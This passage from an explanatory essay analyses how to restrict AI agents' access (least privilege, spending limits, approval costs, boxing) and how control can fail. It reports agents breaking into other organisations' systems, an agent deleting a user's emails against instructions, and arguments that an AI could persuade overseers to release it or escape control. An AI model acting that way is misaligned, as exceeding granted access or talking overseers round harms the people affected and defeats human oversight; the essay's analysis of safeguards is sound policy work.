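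It is also not quite clear where they draw the line. Their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, but their text reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The narrower definition is more useful now that ordinary coding assistants routinely write and run programs, usually within set limits.

The levels describe control over a program, not control over resources. A model that can only fill in a payment form can empty a bank account in one step if the form has no upper limit. A fully autonomous agent on a computer with no network connection and no passwords can affect little beyond that computer, unless it persuades somebody to connect it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent given access to somebody's bank account to shop for them could drain it. They wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had refrained from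 releasing agents that made purchases on their own, but by 2026 an AI was reportedly managing a shop.

None of these writers relies on the paperclip story being plausible. Pinker mocks it, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues mention it once in passing. A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal calls the paperclip maximiser farcical but takes seriously the damage software could do without a will of its own. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers studying environmental warnings of catastrophe. They concluded that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary remedies are "much closer at hand and less sweeping" than either side supposes.

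The best example for advocates of restriction is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, which is a closed-off environment meant to contain a program. OpenAI had also disabled safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. People chose all of these conditions and could have chosen differently, which supports the claim that people decide most of what an AI can reach. However, the sandbox was itself a restriction, and it failed to contain the agents.

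### Least privilege

In computer security, this kind of caution is called the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under the principle, every program and every user gets only the permissions needed for the job. Many people at that time shared one large computer, so a fault in one person's program could affect everybody's files. The principle limits the damage from honest mistakes and attacks in the same way, so nobody has to know in advance which to expect.

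Some of the definitions in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) fit AI agents well. The paper distinguishes permission to read something from permission to write to it. It defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement, and a "protected subsystem" as one that lets other programs use its data only through designated entry points.

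A factory could apply all of this to an AI purchasing agent. The agent gets an order form but no email account or web browser, since each extra tool is another way for something to go wrong. It can read the stock levels and the price list, but it can't change them, add a supplier or edit a supplier's bank details. The payment program accepts a supplier number and an amount, and rejects any payment that would take the day's total above a set limit. An employee must approve unusually large orders.

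A spending limit is more reliable when the payment system enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's instructions. An agent told to spend no more than £500 a day may forget the instruction, misread it or let a customer persuade it to exceed the limit. A payment program that rejects any order over that limit works regardless of what the agent has concluded. Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes despite instructions to make a profit, but it never broke the rule against paying for things itself, because it had no means of paying.

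Firms also need to control how access spreads. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "propagation" when someone who has access passes it on to someone else. A purchasing agent that can start other agents might give them its own login, leaving the firm with several buyers where it had approved one. If each agent has its own login, the firm can see which one placed an order and withdraw that agent's access without stopping the rest.

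Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An agent told to "sort out the problem with our wire supplier" might need the contract, the delivery records, an email account or the power to offer a refund, and nobody knows which until it starts. The easiest solution is to let it use an employee's login. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent using the same screens and accounts as a person can delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any warning. A more cautious approach is to give the agent very few permissions at first and let it request more, but this requires someone to be available to answer the requests.

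Least privilege can also conflict with alignment. A model would be better at recognising fraudulent requests if it had access to more personal data about the people making them, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this access would create new opportunities to steal the data. A deployer therefore has to decide how much private information to give a model to improve its judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every action, either the person will start approving actions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system will win. They prefer a mixture of regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and actions that people can undo. They also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated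 trading probably played a part. These can pause trading after a sudden fall in prices even if nobody knows what the trading programs were trying to do.

### Other ways of controlling an AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an AI into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. IEET lists the four kinds of capability control he considers:

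- Boxing isolates the AI from the outside world.
- Incentive design gives it reasons to cooperate.
- Stunting limits its abilities, for example by giving it slow hardware or little information.
- Tripwires test for signs of danger and shut it down if they find any.

Restricting access is a form of capability control, although the name is slightly misleading because the AI remains just as clever, as a brilliant buyer does when given a £500 spending limit. The word's meaning in computer security fits better. Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder has permission to use something, so restricting access means handing out fewer tickets.

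Boxing is the closest of Bostrom's four methods to restricting access, but its aim is more extreme. EA Forum's *AI boxing* defines it as building an AI's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside world. A purchasing agent with no outside interaction can't purchase anything, so few firms would pay for one. Restricting access means choosing which interactions to allow. The 1975 paper makes a similar distinction between "complete isolation", in which nothing can pass between compartments, and "confinement", in which a borrowed program may use someone's data but can't release it.

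An off switch stops everything at once, but only if somebody presses it in time. To partly address this, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, suggests building controls into AI chips so that a model can run only for a limited amount of computation and then stops unless somebody renews its permission. People would then have to act to keep the model running, rather than to stop it. But this places no limit on what the model does before the permission runs out. If an agent gets an hour at a time and can move $20 million in a minute, hourly renewal is a weak safeguard. Aguirre also proposes giving each chip a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit what the system can reach while it is running.

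Motivation selection, which includes Russell's remedy for the coffee robot, can work alongside restricted access, as a simple formula shows:

expected harm = chance of serious misuse × damage within reach

A better goal reduces the chance of misuse, and a spending limit reduces the damage an AI can do. If each falls to a tenth, the expected harm falls to a hundredth. This assumes that the two are independent, which may not be true for a very capable AI, because one whose goal required more money could try to get round the limit.

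Bostrom thought that people would have to put any controls on an AI's capabilities or motives in place before it became superintelligent, since it might be impossible to constrain afterwards. He regarded capability control as a supplement to getting the AI's motives right. That ranking makes sense for an AI that could defeat any restriction. It is almost reversed for an AI purchasing agent in 2026, because the agent's owner can easily set a spending limit but has no dependable way to inspect its motives.

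### What a restriction costs

Restrictions slow work down and use up staff time, so a firm will want to know whether they are worth it. Suppose a factory's purchasing agent can reach $20 million, counting cash, credit and the contracts it can sign. Each month there is a 1% chance that it makes a ruinous error and loses all of it:

expected monthly loss = 0.01 × $20,000,000 = $200,000

The agent places 2,000 orders a month. An employee could approve every order at a cost of $15 each:

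cost of approval = 2,000 × $15 = $30,000

If the employee catches every ruinous error, the firm is $170,000 better off each month. It would break even if the employee caught only 15% of them, since 15% of $200,000 is $30,000.

The employee may not catch even 15% of ruinous errors. If one month in a hundred is bad, and one order in that month is ruinous, the employee will see one ruinous order in every 200,000, or one in more than eight years of approving orders all day. Someone who has clicked "approve" 150,000 times without incident is unlikely to be reading closely. If the employee catches 10% of ruinous errors, approval saves $20,000 a month but costs $30,000.

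A spending limit does better in this example. Suppose the agent can commit no more than $500,000 a month on its own:

expected monthly loss = 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

A manager reviews the orders that would exceed the limit. If there are 20 of these a month and each review costs $150, the reviews cost $3,000 a month. The firm has removed most of the risk, and its manager reads 20 orders carefully instead of skimming 2,000. The limit has to apply to the monthly total, because an agent with a limit of $500,000 per order could still lose $20 million in 40 orders. Once the limit is in place, having the manager review all the small orders as well would cost $30,000 to prevent an expected loss of $5,000.

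The case for approval also weakens as the agent improves. Without a spending limit, and with an employee who catches every error, the firm breaks even when:

chance of ruin = $30,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 0.15%

Below that probability, approval costs more than it saves. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $20,000 a month, so the firm saves an average of $10,000 a month by letting the agent order on its own. It might reasonably keep the checks anyway, because a bankrupt firm can't make up the loss in later months. People buy insurance for the same reason. But a manager under pressure to cut costs will see $30,000 a month being spent on a problem that has never occurred. If a thousand such firms drop the checks, on average one will be ruined each month.

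The firm's calculation also leaves out everybody else. Suppose the ruinous error would cost suppliers, customers and neighbours another $180 million, perhaps because the agent orders the wrong chemical and it ends up in a river. Counting their losses, approval is worthwhile down to a much smaller chance:

$30,000 ÷ $200,000,000 = 0.015%

When the chance of ruin is between 0.015% and 0.15%, approval is worth the money for society as a whole but not for the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in the history of steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies cut corners on safety because other people bore much of the cost. They say the race to cut corners ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Without such a rule, the factory whose agent has a 0.1% chance of ruin saves $10,000 a month by dropping approval, while its neighbours take on an expected loss of $180,000.

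## Control that a system gains without being given it

The calculations about approval and spending limits assume that the purchasing agent can reach only what the factory has given it. The case for restriction similarly assumes that people decide most of what an AI can reach. There are at least three ways an AI could gain control that nobody decided to give it. People may act on its advice and move money that it has no access to. Permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. The system may also exceed its permissions.

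### Bostrom's isolated superintelligence

Bostrom remarked in 2003 that even a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it. The isolation would then have worked until someone with the authority to end it decided to do so.

Bostrom mentioned "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this and cited a 2002 web page by Yudkowsky called "The AI Box Experiment". In this role-play, Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. The evidence is thin because no AI took part and the person guarding the box had nothing dangerous to release. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, now similarly predicts that a superintelligent AI will persuade "the people in charge of the switch" not to turn it off, according to Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI,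 tech leaders say*.

After the remark about handlers, Bostrom concludes that the best protection is to give a superintelligence "philanthropic values". If it could outplan, persuade or overpower anybody who tried to contain it, its makers could protect people only by choosing its goals. A goal also has an advantage over a restriction, because an AI would have a reason to keep its goal, whether good or bad, but may gain by removing a restriction.

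This reasoning assumes that a superintelligence would be as persuasive as Bostrom supposed. Whether it also applies to less capable systems depends on how much they can get people to do through text alone.

### When people act on its advice

Suppose the factory's AI has no accounts and only recommends where to buy wire. If the manager nearly always follows the recommendation without checking it, the AI is in effect choosing the supplier, although a list of its permissions would show nothing. Now suppose a thousand factories ask the same model, each spends £500 a day on wire, and nine in ten do as it suggests:

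money that follows the model's advice = 1,000 × £500 × 0.9 = £450,000 a day

No one gave the model a budget of that size. Harmful patterns in its recommendations are harder to spot than in those of a trade magazine, because the model can give each factory a different recommendation, while every reader of the magazine sees the same one. The magazine has a similar influence over which suppliers are chosen, but nobody expects it to take over the steel industry.

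Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would escape their control and too little about the power it would give whoever uses it. A system that never left its computer could still tell somebody how to make a terrible weapon, and that person would then make it. Keeping laboratories and machines away from the AI would not help, because the person may already have them.

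Restrictions on the resources themselves would still help. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to his own scenario is that society can control the equipment for making viruses, whoever asks to use it. He expects such measures to work well in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up with a superintelligence. On a smaller scale, a bank that enforces the factory's daily limit will stop a manager following bad advice as readily as it stops an agent.

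An AI adviser can also become hard to remove. Nielsen doubts that people could simply turn off a platform like Facebook, even if it did more harm than good, because society depends on it and powerful interests have grown up around it. A factory that has let all its experienced buyers go since the AI arrived is in a similar position. The owner now depends on the AI's advice, even though the AI has no more permissions than it had at the start.

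None of this requires the AI to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned them a human or an AI persuader, and nobody told them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

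The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which the AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
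| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment used real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children. After talking for about ten minutes, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who spoke to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had talked about something else, and those who spoke to the AI gave 21.3p more.

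The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote so much more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

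So an AI can get people to give money through text alone, and can raise more than people who do this for a living. But a donor is easier to persuade than the overseer of a restricted system. The donors gave less than a pound to a good cause, and nobody had told them to refuse. An overseer knows that the other party is an AI, has instructions to say no, and can ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI could persuade human auditors, but they did not test it.

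Their average also exaggerates the likely effect on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a system. Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from donors giving larger amounts, which has no equivalent in a yes-or-no decision. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

Other results are less comforting. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. An overseer would presumably begin by opposing release. The effects faded greatly over the following months, and after about four and a half months the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less for an overseer, who needs to be persuaded only long enough to approve something irreversible.

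An overseer may also have to refuse many times. Hinton said of cyberattacks, according to Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that the attacker has to succeed only once and the defender every time. Suppose an overseer has a 0.1% chance of wrongly granting any one request, and the system makes 1,000 of them:

chance that one overseer grants at least one = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If every request needs the approval of two overseers who judge it independently, the chance that both are wrong about the same request is one in a million:

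chance that two overseers grant at least one = 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The second overseer makes an enormous difference, but only if the two are independent. If both read the same AI-written summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so at least one needs another source of information. The experiments also suggest limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages to its overseers. Even with these limits, the AI would be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

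### When harmless permissions add up

Suppose the factory's purchasing department lets the agent add suppliers to the approved list, and its finance department lets the agent pay any supplier on that list. Each permission seems safe alone, because adding a supplier moves no money and the list restricts who can be paid. Together they let the agent pay anybody, because it can add the payee to the list first. To prevent this well-known problem, accountants give the two jobs to different people.

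Each department made a deliberate decision, but nobody decided to let the agent pay anyone it liked. This still counts as granted access, because the factory could have noticed the problem by comparing the two permissions. If one permission comes from the factory and the other from a different company, it is harder to say who could have noticed, since each may not know what the other has allowed. The premise that people decide what an AI can reach then holds only for each permission taken separately.

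Checking every combination takes far longer than checking every permission. An agent with 20 permissions has:

pairs = (20 × 19) ÷ 2 = 190

groups of three = (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ 6 = 1,140

If each check takes a minute, a reviewer can check an agent's 20 permissions individually in 20 minutes, but needs about 22 hours to check every pair and group of three. A 21st permission adds another 20 pairs.

A reviewer checking pairs of permissions can save time by starting with those that include a permission to act. In *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, published in The New Indian Express, Ramarao Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of an AI company, distinguishes between giving an agent information and giving it authority. For example, an AI needs only information to draft an email but needs authority to send it. If only 4 of the 20 permissions give authority, 120 of the 190 pairs involve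 only information, and the reviewer can begin with the other 70. The distinction is imperfect because some information, such as a password, can also give an agent authority.

A bad combination of permissions can do damage even if the AI isn't scheming. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, gives the example of an agent told to cut the cost of a company's computers, which might decide to shut some of them down. The agent could reasonably be given permission both to see the bills and to stop machines for that job.

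Limits on results also help, because they work even if nobody foresaw how the agent could combine its permissions. For example, a cap on the factory's total daily payments applies whichever permissions the agent used to make them.

### When a system exceeds its permissions

In July and August 2026, as Egan reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

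One explanation is that the companies did not apply their restrictions properly. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on security lapses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, which may be because the problem is hard or because all the labs are rushing.

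The other explanation is that restrictions stop working as systems become more capable. Hinton expects smarter systems to have "more and more ability to escape control", and doubts that people can contain them by outthinking them. If he is right, better security only delays their escape.

Each explanation may be right about some of the incidents. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, treats OpenAI's case as a sign of increasing ability and Anthropic's as the result of a badly configured test environment. For both, it recommends tighter control over what a model can reach and which permissions it has. This would address bad configuration better than increasing ability, because a sufficiently able model might get past the tighter controls too.

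To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same well-built restriction against increasingly capable models. The public record can't replace such tests, because companies report breaches but seldom count the failed attempts. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If those came from 10,000 test runs, the containment failure rate would be 0.8%, but if they came from 10 million, it would be 0.0008%. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* raises the question of how far the incidents support the claim that increasingly capable systems may become difficult to control. They support it somewhat, since these were among the most capable models in existence and the companies that built them failed to contain them, but they can't show that a more careful company would have failed too.

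The two explanations also overlap, because whether a restriction is adequate depends on the system it restrains. As models improve, companies have to do more to restrain them properly. If only a few excellent engineers can manage it, most deployers' restrictions will fail, and it will make little practical difference whether people blame the deployers or the models.

### How strong a restriction has to be

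The argument for restricting access therefore holds only if the restriction is stronger than the system it restrains. The restriction must withstand every method the system could use, since the system needs only one that works. For example, a payment limit that no software could break is still weak if the AI can talk a clerk into raising it.

The value of a restriction depends heavily on this condition. Suppose the factory's limit lets its agent spend £15,000 a month, and a further £20 million lies beyond the limit. Without the limit, the agent could reach all £20,015,000. With it:

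expected amount within reach = £15,000 + chance of getting past the limit × £20,000,000

If an ordinary agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the limit in a month, the expected amount is £17,000, and the limit has removed about 99.9% of the exposure. If a superintelligence has a 90% chance, the expected amount is £18,015,000, and the limit has removed only about 10%. Even 10% is an overestimate, because a superintelligence that got past the limit would be very unlikely to stop at one factory's money.

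Current systems are closer to the ordinary agent. Many of their failures are mistakes, and an agent that has misread a decimal point doesn't look for a way round the limit that stops it. The incidents of 2026 show that some systems do look for one, so deployers can't assume that every limit will hold. But companies can find the fault afterwards, repair it and try again.

A superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, would be far better than its overseers at planning and at dealing with people, the abilities it would need to get past them. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, so an adequate restriction might become useless within days. Many people doubt that this will ever happen. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told ABC News that the arguments for AI doomsday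 scenarios "just don't really hold water". If he is right, competent engineering and enough money can keep restrictions stronger than the systems they contain.

Deployers can also test whether a restriction is strong enough for a current system. Before they connect anything valuable, they can have specialists, helped by the most capable models available, spend a month trying to break the restriction. Nobody can run that test with a superintelligence, because none exists, and if one did, a failed test could cause the disaster the restriction was meant to prevent.

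## Whether restriction only moves the problem to whoever connects the model

Even a restriction strong enough to hold a current AI system does nothing until somebody applies it. "Do not give it control" is advice to everyone who might connect a model to a bank account, a database or a machine. There are thousands of such people, and some of them gain by ignoring the advice. The criticism is that safety then depends on the least careful of them, so restriction only moves the problem from the people who train the model to the people who connect it.

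The number of deployers matters a great deal here. Suppose 1,000 of them use the same model, and each has a 0.5% chance of connecting it recklessly, for example by giving it an administrator's login and no spending limit. If they decide independently:

chance that at least one is reckless = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average 995 of the 1,000 deployers are careful, but at least one is almost certainly reckless. To bring the chance of that down to 10%, each deployer's chance of being reckless would have to be about fifty times lower, at 0.01%.

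Real deployers don't decide independently, because they copy each other's arrangements and accept the same default settings. In the extreme case, all 1,000 follow one setup guide, which has a 0.5% chance of being reckless. The chance of any reckless connection is then only 0.5%, but if the guide is reckless, all 1,000 deployers make the same mistake. The average number of reckless deployers is still five, the same as if they had decided independently.

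The 0.5% figure is invented, and a reckless connection leads to disaster only if the system misbehaves with something valuable in reach. How much the criticism matters depends on how many deployers have reason to be reckless and on what happens when one connects a model recklessly.

### Why deployers would ignore the advice

One proposal for keeping AI safe is to build only "tool AIs", which give information and leave every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea, used Google Maps as his example. Unlike an agent, which would drive the car, Google Maps scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

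The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people won't be content with tools. They want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about the route. He also thinks the person who approves each action becomes a bottleneck. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when one of its steps does not. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

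The bottleneck gets worse as the AI improves. Say the factory's AI takes nine minutes to choose a wire supplier and a manager takes one minute to approve the choice. A new model then does its part in nine seconds, or 0.15 minutes:

time per order with the old model = 9 + 1 = 10 minutes

time per order with the new model = 0.15 + 1 = 1.15 minutes

With the old model, removing the manager's check would have cut ordering time by a tenth. With the new one, it would make ordering almost eight times as fast. The check now looks like the main obstacle, even though the manager is no slower than before.

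A minute's delay hardly matters when a factory buys wire, but no high-frequency trading firm could stay profitable if people had to approve each trade. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that the trading firm Knight Capital ran up huge losses before its staff could work out what was wrong. He also cites the US Air Force, which had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the workload was leading the overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

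The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But the chess player and the program have the same goal, whereas a manager who approves payments is there partly in case the AI is pursuing a different one. The manager can be useful for that even if the AI is much better at choosing wire.

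Gwern also argues, more unusually, that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which sources to consult can learn more from the same effort. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so he thinks it should do at least as well. His argument is a good reason to expect more agents, but a weaker reason to expect them to control money, because most of the actions he describes concern the system's own learning and calculation. A purchasing agent can decide which price lists to read without being able to pay anybody, although letting it read them on the open internet has its own dangers.

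According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, developers are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Because people's preferences differ, he thinks some "will inevitably choose to use agents".

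None of this explains why anybody would connect a dangerous system, a question Carlsmith takes up in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that people wouldn't fly if engineers couldn't build planes that stay in the air, and that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He therefore doubts that companies will knowingly sell systems that are obviously out of control. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to be useful but have a fault that testing doesn't reveal.

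A deployer may connect such a system because it believes the system is safe. Or it may suspect a fault and connect the system anyway, expecting to profit before trouble starts or to contain the trouble when it does. Fear that a competitor will go first makes either decision easier.

When many deployers face the same choice, the one who acts has probably underestimated the danger. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. If twenty bidders guess the value of an oil field, the winner has usually guessed too high. Likewise, if twenty firms estimate the risk of letting an AI handle their payments, and their estimates are right on average, the first to go ahead will probably be one that underestimated it.

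Deployers also leave out costs that fall on other people. Take an accident slightly worse than the chemical spill considered earlier, one that costs outsiders $200 million as well as costing the factory $20 million. If human approval catches every ruinous error, it still pays for the factory only above a 0.15% monthly chance of ruin. Counting the outsiders' losses as well, the $30,000 a month is worth spending above:

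for society = $30,000 ÷ $220,000,000 ≈ 0.014%

At a chance of 0.1%, a factory still gains $10,000 a month by dropping approval. If a thousand factories do the same:

what the factories gain = 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million a month

what outsiders can expect to lose = 1,000 × 0.001 × $200 million = $200 million a month

Each of these managers could defend the decision to a board of directors. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, in which each emitter adds only a little to a harm that everybody shares. But he notes that a sufficiently bad AI accident could quickly hurt the people who caused it, while emitters seldom suffer much from their own emissions.

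The factories that drop approval can also cut their prices. Careful competitors then have to follow or lose business, and over time the most powerful systems may end up with the least careful owners. Carlsmith says this could happen but does not claim it must, partly because careful organisations may have more money and better staff.

### What deployers have done so far

Most large companies seem to be more cautious than these incentives suggest. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes a survey of 500 companies by Infosys, an Indian IT company, and HfS Research, an advisory firm. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% had deployed agents across the whole company, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

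This is decent evidence that companies do not hand over everything as soon as they can. But 12% of 500 is 60 companies, and the criticism would hold with only a few. Only 16% of companies thought their security could readily handle threats specific to agents, which also weakens the case for optimism. The survey is limited because Infosys sells services to companies like these, and because being comfortable with access is different from having granted it.

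Companies may also have commercial reasons to hold back, which Gwern's argument mostly leaves out. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most businesses can't yet justify the most powerful models and should use cheaper, less capable ones for now. A factory gains little from a more powerful model if a less capable one can already buy its wire.

Individuals can connect an agent without asking a security department. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to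 her computer.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large the software had to condense its record of the work, and her instruction was lost in the process. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

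The job required only permission to read Yue's mail, but she had also given the agent the ability to delete it and relied on an instruction to prevent that. If the agent had only been able to read her mail, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A spending limit that exists only in an agent's instructions has the same weakness.

According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, she called it a "rookie mistake". But she was not new to the problem, since her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She also had a strong incentive to be careful, because the emails were her own. Her case therefore has little to do with competition or harm to outsiders. The agent's convenience and earlier good behaviour were enough for her to trust it with her inbox.

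A company with far more resources also failed to take precautions. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it could not blame a careless customer. The attack was a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that companies have good commercial reasons to be careful.

They responded in September 2026 with an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model. They had also underrated how unevenly AI improves, which led them to underestimate how fast it could advance in fields such as cybersecurity.

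They still think that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to respond. People discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely, even though the damage was fairly small. They say known precautions would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They consider it an open question whether companies will change their behaviour, and they see this as a test of their whole approach.

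The admission matters because OpenAI knew more about the dangers than almost any factory owner could. If it skipped known precautions, there is little reason to expect every small business to take them. The case is weaker evidence of how companies treat finished products, because the commercial caution that Narayanan and Kapoor described comes largely from customers, who can see when a product fails but don't usually see what happens during testing.

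### When every grant of control is reasonable

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no deployer was reckless and no AI tried to seize power.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocratic governments have to keep enough of the population willing to cooperate. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour.

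If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states need people less, and people lose much of their leverage. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment.

The paperclip factory could contribute to this without making any foolish decisions. In the first year it lets an agent choose the wire supplier, because the agent is better at it. The following year the agent sets prices, then screens job applicants, and eventually decides where to build the next factory. The agent does each job well and needs each permission it is given, so the principle of least privilege would allow all of them.

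If companies in general hand over a tenth of their remaining human decisions each year, the share that people still make is:

after 10 years = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

after 20 years = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

No single year looks like a turning point. Carlsmith also notes that deployment is often a series of decisions, each giving a system slightly more influence.

Several pressures keep the process going. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. And if everyone expects AI to do the buying in five years, hardly anyone will train as a buyer today, so the factory will have fewer people to turn to if its managers change their minds.

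The early stages could also be pleasant. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were keeping control. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. They would depend on a system they could neither understand nor influence, as cattle on an industrial farm do.

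Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence public opinion and the governments that might otherwise step in, and that this influence would make the companies richer still. They propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

The argument relies on a long series of incentives, any of which could turn out to be weak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a third of the work, those people would keep some of their leverage. Voters could also act early, while governments still depended on them. The Infosys survey suggests that most companies have barely begun to hand over important decisions, though that would also be true in the first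 few years of a gradual process.

The scenario is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on restricting access one system at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. If a million companies each let software choose a supplier, a court can't sensibly ask which of them went too far, as it could ask who let an agent empty a bank account. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to happen later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

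### Why a deployer may be easier to deal with

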